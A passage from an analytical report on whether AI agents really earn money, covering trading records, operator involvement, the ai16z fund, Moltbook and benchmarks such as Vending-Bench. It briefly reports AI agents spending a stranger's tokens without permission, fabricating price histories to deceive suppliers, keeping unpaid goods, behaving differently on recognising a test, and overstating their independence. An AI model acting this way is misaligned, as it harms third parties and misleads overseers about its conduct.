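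*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a practice account gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 14.4%. This is one of the better published records. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' judgements, so its profit came mainly from a conventional strategy of buying shares that had been rising. Jia and colleagues did test versions that used language models, but only by replaying past data. The account also fell further from its highest point than the index fund did.

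Tests on past market data can overstate a language model's trading skill because its training data may include what happened next. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes an attempt by researchers at Tsinghua University to avoid this problem by removing everything that identified the companies. Ten models traded Chinese shares using data from the start of 2024 to April 10, 2026. Five beat the index, which gained 36.9%, and the best, Qwen 3.6 Plus, gained 85.3%.

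The researchers then extended the market model to cover several influences at once, subtracting the gains that came from the type of share each AI model held, such as shares in small companies. The remaining return, from choosing particular shares, was 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and negative for the other nine models. Qwen's lead of 48 percentage points came from owning the right type of share at the right time. Choosing the type can also be a skill, but Klement describes these choices as accidental.

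*When Agents Trade* (2025) provides more favourable evidence from a live test on shares and crypto, in which agents often beat buying and holding. Its most striking result is a 40.8% gain on Tesla shares with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, which would reach t = 2 in about five weeks. That result stands out among many combinations of agent, model and asset, though, so some of it is probably luck. On another share, the same agent gained 3.8% with one model and lost 6.9% with another. The system rated the most consistent in the study had Sharpe ratios of 1.39 and 1.96 on two shares, and at those ratios would need one to two years to reach t = 2.

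Even a long record of profits can be misleading. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) notes that good forecasters routinely lose money on the largest exchanges for contracts on future events, while traders with no special information can profit from simple rules. An agent's profits on these exchanges would be real, but they would not show that it could predict events.

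### Why the public hears about winners

Survivorship bias comes from judging a group only by the members that remain. People delete losing bots and stop posting about them, so a survey of the remaining bots overstates how well bots do. Selective reporting adds to the problem when someone sees the results and then reports only the best agent or the best week.

The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 AI trading contests. According to Business Standard, every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A reporter could therefore have found a profitable AI to write about in any of the contests.

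DeepSeek's record shows that the choice of date can matter as much. bb.lv's *Интеллектуальное искусство* (2025) reported on December 31 that DeepSeek had turned $10,000 into $22,900 in Alpha Arena, and praised it as a patient sniper. DeepSeek did have that balance midway through the contest, but it had finished with $10,489 when the contest ended eight weeks before the report.

Selection can also hide success. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, writes in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* (on the blog magis) that the public bots' results so far are "indistinguishable from random". But he expects the public won't hear about working strategies for a while, because successful outsiders will learn that trading pays better than gaining followers on X. This is a good reason not to conclude from public failures that no AI can trade well. It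 doesn't make a headline about a particular agent more credible, because that agent's owner has chosen to publicise the result.

### What record would show skill

Yu and colleagues propose that a mature agent should prove that its own software made the trades, and should compare its performance in both good and bad markets with simply holding SOL or ether. They also ask for measures of risk and for realised gains to be reported separately from paper gains. To rule out luck and selection, the record should also cover every agent the operator started, with the rules fixed beforehand, and compare the results after all costs with those of random traders. A Sharpe ratio of 2 above the passive benchmark for a full year would only just reach t = 2, and would be very weak evidence of skill if the operator had run 100 agents and reported only the best.

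No agent has published such a record as of early December 2026. STEWARD's record is a partial example, since STEWARD stored each decision before the outcome was known and no human intervened in the trading. But its trades were simulated, which leaves out the effect of its own orders on prices, and over 102 trading days it would need a Sharpe ratio of about 3.1 to reach t = 2. Grok 4.20 traded real money, but for only two weeks.

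The models in both Alpha Arena seasons date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The contests also gave them fewer resources than a professional trader has. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Business Standard that the same agents should do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. That is plausible, but a profit made there would come partly from the fund's data and systems.

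## What the operator did and what the agent did

Even a trading record long enough to rule out luck would not show how much of the work was done by the operator and how much by the agent. If a person picks the strategy, approves every trade and restarts the software after each crash, that person is responsible for much of the profit, even though a language model wrote the orders. A headline about an AI that made $1 million could describe this arrangement or one where the operator started the agent and then left it alone.

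### The operator's jobs

Operators are often closely involved in one part of the work and absent from another, so a single verdict on an agent's autonomy isn't very useful. It is easier to check each job separately, as the table does for two agents from earlier sections. The Lobstar Wilde column is based mostly on Pash's own account.

| Job | Truth Terminal | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the money | Andreessen, then strangers | Pash, then strangers |
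| Choosing the goal and strategy | Ayrey trained the model, and the bot chose what to write | Pash set the $1 million target, and the agent apparently chose its own trades |
| Approving what the agent does | Ayrey | Apparently nobody |
| Holding the private key | Ayrey | The agent's software could send tokens |
| Fixing failures | Ayrey, who reportedly replaced a false bitcoin address | Pash, who traced the crash behind the mistaken gift |
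| Owning the proceeds in law | A foundation with human custodians, from 2025 | Probably Pash |

The fact that a person set the goal is only weak evidence against an agent's agency. Qu and colleagues note that people still think of most agents as delegated programs that a user launches to pursue the user's aims, but most employees also pursue someone else's aims. Who chose the strategy matters more for the choice test. An operator who says "make money" leaves far more to the agent than one who specifies the product, price and customers.

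A choice is most clearly the agent's own when nobody asked for it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes such a choice, in which an OpenAI agent spent a stranger's practically worthless test-network tokens without permission.

When an operator approves an agent's posts, the operator's influence depends mainly on the share of drafts they reject. An operator who publishes 95 of every 100 drafts is mostly guarding against accidents, while one who publishes only the best five is an editor whose taste contributes a lot to the account's success. Ayrey approved Truth Terminal's posts, but without a count of the drafts he rejected, it is hard to say which kind of operator he was.

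In practice, an agent's proceeds presumably belong legally to the person, company or foundation behind it. The legal theory is unsettled, though, and it is much less clear how a court would treat money that an operator had publicly promised to leave to the agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists legal responsibility among the problems that blockchains do not solve, and Xia and colleagues count legal frameworks for agents on blockchains as an open problem.

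### A wallet makes payments automatic

Companies that build wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn, spend and survive on its own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists this claim as a misconception. The survey comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of university and industry researchers.

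Allen and colleagues think the claim mixes up two meanings of autonomy. AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of strictly following preprogrammed rules. Allen and colleagues call this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a program autonomous if nobody can easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which the survey calls execution autonomy. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but generally lack execution autonomy, because the operator can turn off the server.

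A wallet lets an agent trade and pay automatically, without waiting for a person to approve each transaction, but it doesn't make the model smarter or harder to switch off. Software can also trade and pay automatically through a bank. Allen and colleagues do acknowledge one advantage of blockchains, which is that payments on them are harder to block and the network treats an agent's transaction like anyone else's.

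Their distinction limits what the control test can show. Xia and colleagues place agents on a scale that runs from assistants that only give advice, through agents that make transactions within set limits, to fully autonomous agents that manage their own funds and sign transactions without human approval. Lobstar Wilde would come near the top of this scale. It passes the control test even though Pash could presumably have stopped it or moved its money at any time.

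An off switch is no reason to deny that an agent earned something, since an employee who can be fired at any time still earns a wage. But the switch matters a great deal to anyone worried about agents that pay their own bills after their makers have lost interest, because an agent that can be switched off is not yet one of these.

### Logs, ledgers and absent operators

The most direct evidence would be a log of each time a person changed the instructions, approved or rejected an action, moved money or restarted the software. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* lists logs among the controls that agents need in addition to a blockchain.

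The operator usually keeps the log and could rewrite old entries. Publishing a hash of the log every day would make such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. But the operator could still leave an intervention out when writing the log.

Blockchain records, by contrast, are complete and hard to falsify, but they contain little evidence of who made the decisions. The signature on a transaction looks the same whether the agent's software or a person used the private key. Allen and colleagues write that blockchains "make transactions transparent, not reasoning". Even an entry stating that a particular model gave a particular answer to a question doesn't prove that it did, since anyone can write such an entry. Yu and colleagues encountered this problem with crypto investment agents.

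The ledger can still disprove some stories. If an operator says the agent bought a token because of a post published on Tuesday, but the ledger shows the purchase on Monday, the explanation is false. The ledger also shows which address first funded the wallet and whether money later went to an address known to be the operator's.

A run with the operator absent would be better evidence than either. The operator would announce the dates in advance to rule out selective reporting, then give an outsider the passwords and stay away.

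The run also has to last long enough for something to break. If an agent has a 5% chance each day of a failure it cannot recover from, it would get through a weekend about 90% of the time, but through 30 days only about 21% of the time. An operator might spend only ten minutes a week restarting such an agent, but the income would soon stop without those restarts.

None of the famous earnings stories seems to include a run like this. Alpha Arena came closest, but Nof1 supplied the money, wrote the instructions and ran the contest, so outsiders have to trust its claim that nobody intervened.

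### How Li separated agents from prompted posts

When there is no log or controlled run, the timing of an agent's actions can give some indirect evidence. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used timing to study Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents there appeared to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and declare humanity obsolete, and screenshots spread around the world. Li cites two early reasons to doubt that the agents were acting on their own. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent through an exposed database.

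Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, the framework Pash used for Lobstar Wilde. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular schedule called a heartbeat. On Moltbook the wake-ups were meant to be at least four hours apart, and at each one the agent decided whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, so Li expected human prompting to make the timing irregular. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

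CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a CoV of about 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. The calculation ignores comments because an agent can reply as soon as another agent mentions it.

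Li collected 226,938 posts over 14 days and found 55,932 agents that had posted or commented. Most of them had posted too rarely to classify.

| Class | CoV | Agents | Share of classified agents | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Unclear | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | Above 1.0 | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | None | 46,094 | None | 82.4% |

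Li also traced six viral themes to their earliest posts. Consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts, and none of the six themes began with a clearly regular one. The cryptocurrency finding is the most relevant to earnings stories. Li mentions a memecoin that rose 1,800% on the idea that the machines were sentient, so its buyers may have been paying for human behaviour.

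### The outage as a natural experiment

On January 31, a security breach forced Moltbook offline. When the site came back on February 3, it had reset every agent's login, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an event that no researcher arranged but that should affect two groups differently. If irregular accounts had attentive people behind them, those accounts should have come back first.

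They seem to have done so. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li relies heavily on this result because nothing else confirmed the method. Promotional language in the posts and the profiles of the agents' owners had no significant relationship with timing.

However, the 36.9% does not match the 54.8% that Li gives elsewhere for irregular accounts. Using the higher figure shrinks the difference from 51 percentage points to a still large 33. Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to regular agents, which did not need reconnecting and resumed before people returned. That contradicts the account of the first six hours, and it is hard to see how any agent could have resumed without help if the site had reset every login.

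The outage may also have distorted the measure. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The paper describes removing gaps of less than a second between posts, but not the gap that the outage created. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for three days before the outage and a week after it would have sixty gaps of 4 hours and one of 68. Its CoV would be about 1.6, so it would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. With a 44-hour outage, its CoV would still be about 1.1.

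Any account that posted both before and after the outage could look irregular for this reason, and the accounts that came back within six hours probably include many of those. Some of the 87.7% may therefore be due to the outage gap rather than human prompting. Li has published the code and derived data, so someone could repeat the calculation without the gap.

### Regular timing and real choices

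A regular schedule is also an odd sign of autonomy, because an agent that chooses when to post will post less regularly. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − p). That falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts half the time has a CoV of about 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group. The CoV never exceeds 1 under this formula, so skipping wake-ups would not by itself put an agent in the human-influenced group.

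Operators can easily cause the opposite error on purpose. A person can write an advertisement and have a simple script post it every two hours, and Li acknowledges that operators could schedule their prompts to look like a heartbeat. Something like this may have happened. The agents in the autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or roughly every two hours, although the heartbeat was supposed to leave at least four hours between visits. Their operators had probably put many of them on timers. In Allen and colleagues' terms, regular posting is evidence of automation.

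Li had no set of accounts whose operators had disclosed what they did, so nobody knows the method's error rate. The study also took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools, and Li warns that errors may remain. The 54.8% is probably too high because of the outage gap, while the 15.3% could be wrong in either direction. The exposed database and the small number of owners are better reasons to distrust Moltbook's viral posts than the timing is.

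### Using timing to check payments

Blockchains record the time of each payment, so anyone could calculate the same measure for an agent's wallet. It would work for scheduled payments, such as server rent, but badly for sales and trades, which would be irregular even if fully automated because customers can arrive and prices can move at any time.

Reaction times are more useful. If a wallet answers orders within two seconds at every hour of the day for a month, software is almost certainly signing the transactions. That would help with the control test but would not show that a language model made the decisions, since a ten-line script can react just as fast.

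An outage at the company that supplies an agent's model could help show whether the agent chooses its own trades. An agent that depends on the model should stop making new decisions during the outage. If its wallet keeps trading as usual, something else must be choosing the trades, such as a person, a backup model or a fixed rule. Fixed rules chose the trades in the practice account that Jia and colleagues described. Model companies usually announce outages, so an outsider could check this without the operator's help. One pause in trading would prove little, because the agent might have had no reason to trade, but pauses during several outages would be hard to explain as coincidence.

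### Keys that the operator cannot read

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor. Even the computer's owner should be unable to change a program running there or read its secrets. The program can create a private key and use it to sign payments without revealing the key. *Trustless Autonomy* (2025) describes agents that hold their wallet keys this way and control their own social media accounts.

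The hardware can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. Outsiders can compare the attestation with the published code. This is much better evidence of who holds the key than an operator's promise.

Sealing the key away does less for the other jobs. The developer still wrote the program and may have left in a command that only the developer can use, so somebody has to read the code. The operator may also be able to cut the power. *Trustless Autonomy* points out that language models still make things up, and that nobody can correct an agent that nobody can interfere with. A sealed key would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending its tokens to a stranger.

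In most agents, by contrast, ordinary software on somebody's computer sends questions to a model over the internet. The host, meaning whoever runs that computer, can change the model's answers or make them up. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) names Truth Terminal among the agents with this weakness, and cites a case in which developers impersonated their own agents for money. The paper also examines seven platforms for so-called autonomous agents. Four left the operator in control of what the agent ran, and the other three had only partial remedies.

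In their solution, an independent server called a notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent and the model company. The notary signs a record of the exchange without being able to read it, and an outsider can use that record to check that an answer came from the declared model. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that attaches such proofs to its decisions. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when they used secure hardware to relay the messages instead. The delay hardly matters for an agent that trades a few times a day.

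A mathematical proof of the model's calculations would remove the need to trust the model company, but it currently takes far too long to produce. Grigor and colleagues report about 15 seconds per token (here, a small piece of text) for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times fewer than a modern language model has.

The notary's record proves that an answer is genuine, but a host can keep asking until it gets an answer it likes. If a model recommends buying a certain coin in 20% of its answers, a host that asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one genuine recommendation to publish. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can hold answers back, delay them or reuse old ones. They describe an agent fully independent of its host as a goal for future work.

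### ai16z, a fund "fully managed" by an AI

The ai16z fund shows what can happen when investors have no such evidence. It launched in October 2024 on Daos.fun, a site for pooled crypto funds, and its name played on a16z, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reports that the fund's page described it as "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen", an AI character. The launch statement from ai16z (2024), signed by the character as "Founding AI", promised a high degree of autonomy even in the early stages, with secure hardware to come later.

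The project's own notes from the same week describe a much less finished system. According to ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), a summary of a public audio discussion, the bot was already writing posts on X with little human help, but its developers were still building its ability to trade and expected it to trade autonomously soon. ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024) says that the agents ran on test servers and developers' machines. Trading would begin with technical tests, move on to simulated trades and only then use real assets.

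On the day of that second discussion, the fund had a market capitalisation of nearly $100 million after attention from Andreessen, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024). The fund's creator, Shaw Walters, told the site that the plan was for the AI to run the fund using its members' advice. Buyers had given the fund this paper value before its AI manager had made a real trade.

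Protos soon reported that people were running the fund and that a human controlled the private keys. It also reported that most of the fund's assets were in a token from another of Walters's projects, so the fund's value depended largely on the price of a related memecoin.

The ai16z token peaked on January 2, 2025. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* gives a peak market capitalisation of $2.5 billion, while the later lawsuit puts it above $2.6 billion. There is less evidence about who was making the trades by then. ai16z was one of the active traders whose trades Yu and colleagues could not attribute to software or people. More than a year after the launch, Grigor and colleagues found that ElizaOS, the project's software for building agents, still required users to trust the host and had only experimental support for the promised secure hardware.

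On April 20, 2026, a token buyer filed a proposed class action in a federal court in New York against Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others. The complaint alleges that the defendants falsely marketed the fund as autonomous when Walters and other insiders controlled it, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, the supply grew from 1.1 billion to 11 billion tokens when the project swapped its token for a new one in late 2025, and the complaint alleges that 40% of the new supply went to insiders. The complaint also identifies at least 3,945 wallets that lost money.

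In August 2026 Walters announced a settlement that gave a group of holders the project's remaining treasury and available funds. He called their claim "ridiculous" and said the project had settled because it could not afford to fight. The Defiant put the token's value at about $305,000, although that figure may cover only old tokens that holders never exchanged.

The settlement is weak evidence about who ran the fund, because a defendant short of money may settle even a bad claim. The notes from October 2024 are much stronger evidence. The project published them long before the lawsuit, and they show that the AI was not yet trading while the fund's page credited it with managing everything. But they don't show who made the decisions at the peak a couple of months later. If the fund was autonomous by then, a log of interventions and an attested key would have given Walters a good defence.

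The end of the project also shows who owned it in practice. Walters announced that the team had handed over the treasury, that he owned the intellectual property and that he was starting again. The AI had signed the launch statement as a founder, but it does not seem to have had a say in any of this.

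## Demand that exists because the seller is an AI

*Novelty demand* is buying or giving that happens because the seller or recipient is an AI. An agent may choose its own products, sign its own payments and run for months without its operator, and still earn most of its money from people curious about an AI with a shop. A log of the operator's interventions cannot detect this demand because it doesn't record why people paid.

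### How a story turns into income

News coverage can increase novelty demand, which then leads to more coverage. For example, when a news site reports that an AI has made $10,000, some readers look up the agent and buy something or send a tip. The operator then announces a larger total, which gives journalists a new story. Blockworks' *Crypto AI agents are mostly old tech in new packaging* describes most popular crypto projects of this type as chatbots with memecoins attached, made in the hope that more attention to the bot will attract more investment. Unflattering stories can also attract buyers, as when LOBSTAR's price rose after its agent gave away its tokens by mistake.

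Suppose the coverage of each dollar of income brings in another r dollars. If r is less than one, an initial $1,000 grows to

$1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = $1,000 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.8, the total income is $5,000. If the public becomes half as responsive, r falls to 0.4 and the total drops by two-thirds, to about $1,667.

This demand will probably fall as agents become common. The hundredth AI millionaire will get less press than the first, and a buyer who only wanted to see what an AI would sell has little reason to buy again. More agents will also be competing for the buyers who are still curious.

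A revenue total cannot show how much of the demand exists because the seller is an AI. It combines purchases by curious readers with purchases by people who needed the product, and the payments look the same.

### Selling the same thing with and without the label

The most direct way to measure this demand is to sell one product at one price on a website and tell only some visitors, chosen at random, that an AI runs the shop. The difference in average spending per visitor between the two groups is the effect of telling them. The effect may be negative, because some people distrust AI work or object to it, and an operator who hears only from excited customers won't notice the people who left.

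If 2% of visitors buy from one version and 3% from the other, the test needs about 3,800 visitors per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It also has to be fair to buyers, who may assume they are dealing with a person. An honest design could mention the AI in the headline of one version and in the small print of the other, but this only measures the effect of making the label prominent.

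The dot-com boom is an older example of a label changing what people pay. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that companies that changed their names to Internet-related ones had abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online.

*What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) found that share prices rose significantly more when a company combined the new name with other strategic moves. Both results can be right, since a company may do a lot of business online without announcing anything new. An agent's income can likewise come partly from the AI label and partly from the product.

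Cooper and colleagues found no sign that the gain faded afterwards, which is a reason not to assume every label effect is brief. But a share price can stay high as long as the current owners remain optimistic, while a shop has to find buyers every month. The state of the market mattered too. Rau writes in *Name Changes* that investors in hot markets buy companies with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry.

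Renamed companies differ from other companies in many ways, so memecoins are a cleaner test of what a name can do. *Names without information* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 458,174 tokens launched between February and June 2026 on four.meme, a site similar to pump.fun. All the tokens followed the same template and carried no right to any income. The researchers scored each name's appeal and checked whether the token attracted an outside buyer within an hour.

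About 35% of the tokens with the least appealing names attracted an outside buyer, compared with 53% of those with the most appealing names. Nearly all of this gap disappeared when Cao and colleagues compared tokens from the same creator and adjusted for the minute of launch. A name one standard deviation more appealing then raised the chance of an outside buyer by only 0.29 percentage points, and even that small effect was not confirmed in a second set of tokens. The creators who chose appealing names were apparently better at attracting buyers for other reasons. Similarly, if shops that advertise their AI earn more than shops that don't, the reason may be their owners' skill at marketing rather than the AI label.

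Names also attracted less money as more tokens used them. The first token with a given name typically drew about 1.8 BNB (the blockchain's currency) in its first hour, the second about 0.9 and the twentieth about 0.7. These amounts are approximate because they are converted from averages on a compressed scale. Cao and colleagues think a name works more like a meeting point for attention, which loses its value when many tokens share it. If buyers simply liked the name, it should keep attracting them.

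Other creators copied about a quarter of new names within 30 days, and half of those copies appeared within 1.1 minutes. An agent with a real product is harder to copy than a name, so its novelty should last longer. The study also did not look separately at names that refer to AI.

Very little of the money reached the people who launched the tokens. Some buyers lost a total of $143.9 million, while others gained $136.2 million and creators gained $7 million on their own holdings. Heavy trading in an agent's token may therefore mostly move money between speculators.

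Some donors give to a fundraiser that openly identifies itself as AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reports that an AI avatar helped raise $2 million for 50 institutions in less than a year, an average of $40,000 each. The avatar sent donors videos by text and email in a pilot that included more than a dozen colleges and universities. Many of the donors might have given anyway. To measure the effect of the AI label, the institutions would need to send half of their donors the same appeals from a human fundraiser.

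### Comparing the agent with a person or a script

A label test doesn't measure how many extra people visit a shop because an AI seller is a novelty. Suppose an AI's shop gets 10,000 visitors and a similar shop run by a person gets 2,000. If 2% of visitors to each shop spend $20, the AI takes in $4,000 and the person $800. Removing the label from the AI's website might not change the share of visitors who buy, even though $3,200 of the shop's income came from extra traffic.

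A researcher can measure this demand by comparing the AI's account with a human-owned account that sells the same products at the same prices. If both accounts have the same reach throughout, the comparison shows which one earns more per follower but leaves out the extra reach the AI gets from novelty. If the accounts only start with the same reach, the comparison includes that extra reach, along with any skill the agent has at attracting followers.

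Adding an account run openly by a simple script, a bot with no language model, helps separate novelty from skill. If the script earns nearly as much as the agent, people are mostly paying because the seller is a bot. The researcher would need several accounts of each kind, since luck strongly affects which ones become popular.

### Income after the coverage stops

An outsider who cannot run an experiment can track an agent's income as press coverage declines. Suppose an agent earns $10,000 in the month of its big story, then $6,000, $4,000, $3,000 and $2,500. The part above $2,000 halves every month, so the income seems to be settling at $2,000 a month. Of the $25,500 total, about $10,000 is steady income and $15,500 is temporary. An agent that earned $5,100 in each of the five months would have the same total but no decline.

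Falling income can also mean that the product was bad or that a cheaper competitor arrived. With subscriptions, people may keep paying for months after losing interest. Comparing the agent with similar human businesses and counting cancellations would help. Every new burst of coverage raises income, so income needs to be measured during a period without new coverage.

It also helps to check who the buyers are and whether they return. Someone who buys one e-book from an AI and never comes back may have been curious, but few people buy the same e-book twice from any seller. Repeat orders are better evidence for a service that customers need regularly, such as translation. Buyers who build agents themselves are harder to classify because they may want the product or just a close look at how another agent works. The same problem arises with the customers of an AI agent called Felix.

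### The AI Village fundraisers

AI Village ran charity campaigns in two consecutive years, so one can check for a decline. The organisation AI Digest gives the agents their own computers and streams their work to the public. In spring 2025, the agents, four at a time, spent 30 days raising money, and visitors could write to them in a shared chat.

Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984. Four agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days, or about 240 hours in total, so they raised about $8.27 an hour. This leaves out the cost of running the models and staff time.

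*Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, the agents' final appeal, lists 17 supporters for one charity and 9 for the other. Together they gave 28.3% of the $7,000 goal, an average of about $76 each. Most of the supporters were probably already interested in AI or in effective charities, since the agents' outreach included a Twitter account, a question-and-answer session, a press release and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some might have given to these charities without the agents.

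Staff steered the campaign by replacing weaker models with newer ones, urging the agents to stop writing documents and progress trackers, and telling GPT-4.1 to go to sleep because it was getting in the way of the others. They also started moderating the chat earlier than planned, after visitors had diverted agents into making games and watching cat videos and inspired them to try setting up an OnlyFans page. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented an email address for a message thanking donors, a human had to explain why the message could not arrive. The same model had set up the first donation page and done most of the successful publicity.

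In spring 2026, a larger group of agents using newer models held an anniversary campaign for Doctors Without Borders. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports that it raised $510 from 17 donors, about 26% of the first year's total. The drop in the average gift, from about $76 to $30, explains more of the decline than the drop in the number of donors. This decline, despite better agents, is consistent with fading novelty.

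Other differences could also explain the decline. The new campaign supported a different charity, and the agents needed approval before contacting strangers. For weeks they thought they had already beaten the previous year's total, which they believed was only $232. A Claude model wrote the summary that gives these details, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. Two campaigns with so few donors are fairly weak evidence of a trend.

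There is better evidence that some people gave because the fundraisers were AIs. One donor wrote, "Anything that thinks is my brother," on *AI Village Turns 1*, a donation page by the account claude.opus.46.model. Another wrote the agents a poem, and one gift came jointly from a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the page, and the person it worked for. A human fundraiser for the same charity would be very unlikely to receive these messages. But one donor also praised the charity, and most of the 17 donors' reasons are unknown.

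The second campaign also had more human help than the agents advertised. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, gemini-3-1-pro wrote that the team was collaborating "entirely on our own", but one supporter told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, suggested making a game and reported problems with the links. The staff also corrected the agents' mistake about the previous total and told them to be more creative.

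### Tests with little or no novelty demand

Simulated customers aren't curious about AI, so a simulated business can test an agent's commercial ability without the demand that comes from the novelty of an AI seller. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It must find suppliers, negotiate, manage its stock and set prices. As of late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times as much.

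Some of the simulated income would be hard to keep in a real business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5 making up price histories to mislead suppliers and GPT-6 Sol keeping goods it had not paid for. A real supplier could stop delivering or sue.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses real work but has trained evaluators stand in for the clients. It describes 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, worth $143,991 in total. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. They judge the quality of the finished files, so an AI gets no credit for having an interesting story.

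The best score rose from 2.5% when the test began in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in the ranking of November 10, 2026. The table compares three models that have taken both tests.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12th place | 41.3% |
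| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 20.8% |

Fable 5.2's low ranking in the vending test may partly reflect its suspicion of the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised Vending-Bench and remembered how its sales formula worked. It suspected, partly correctly, that supplier failures and customer complaints were part of the test. It also placed small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. An agent that suspects a test may run a simulated shop quite differently from a real one.

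The freelance scores are high enough that such work might cover an agent's running costs. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, so a model that completed 41.3% of them regardless of price would earn about $248 per attempt. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a budget of up to $150 per project for the earlier Fable 5. If Fable 5.2 has a similar budget, it could make a profit even when it spends the full amount. Fable 5, with a success rate of 15.8%, would have earned only about $95 per attempt.

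Half the projects cost $200 or less, so this estimate assumes that the model's successes include expensive ones. The Center for AI Safety's July results offer some support for that assumption, because success rates did not fall on projects that took humans longer. The estimate also relies on human evaluators. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%, so a company that lets an AI grade its agent's work could greatly overestimate what clients would buy.

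The larger problem is that the *Remote Labor Index* supplies the work, so the agent doesn't have to find a client, agree on a price or deal with changing requests. Scale Labs also excluded physical work and projects that need long-term evaluation. If the model can do a $600 project for $150, clients have a good reason to use it themselves or demand a lower price from the agent.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on these benchmarks to rise with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could automate a whole profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

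Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* fills part of the gap by having AI models start real businesses. According to GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів*, the test began on November 30, 2026 and lasted 77 hours. Each of three models launched five businesses with $1,000 apiece. They could build websites and buy ads but could not send unsolicited sales messages.

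| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

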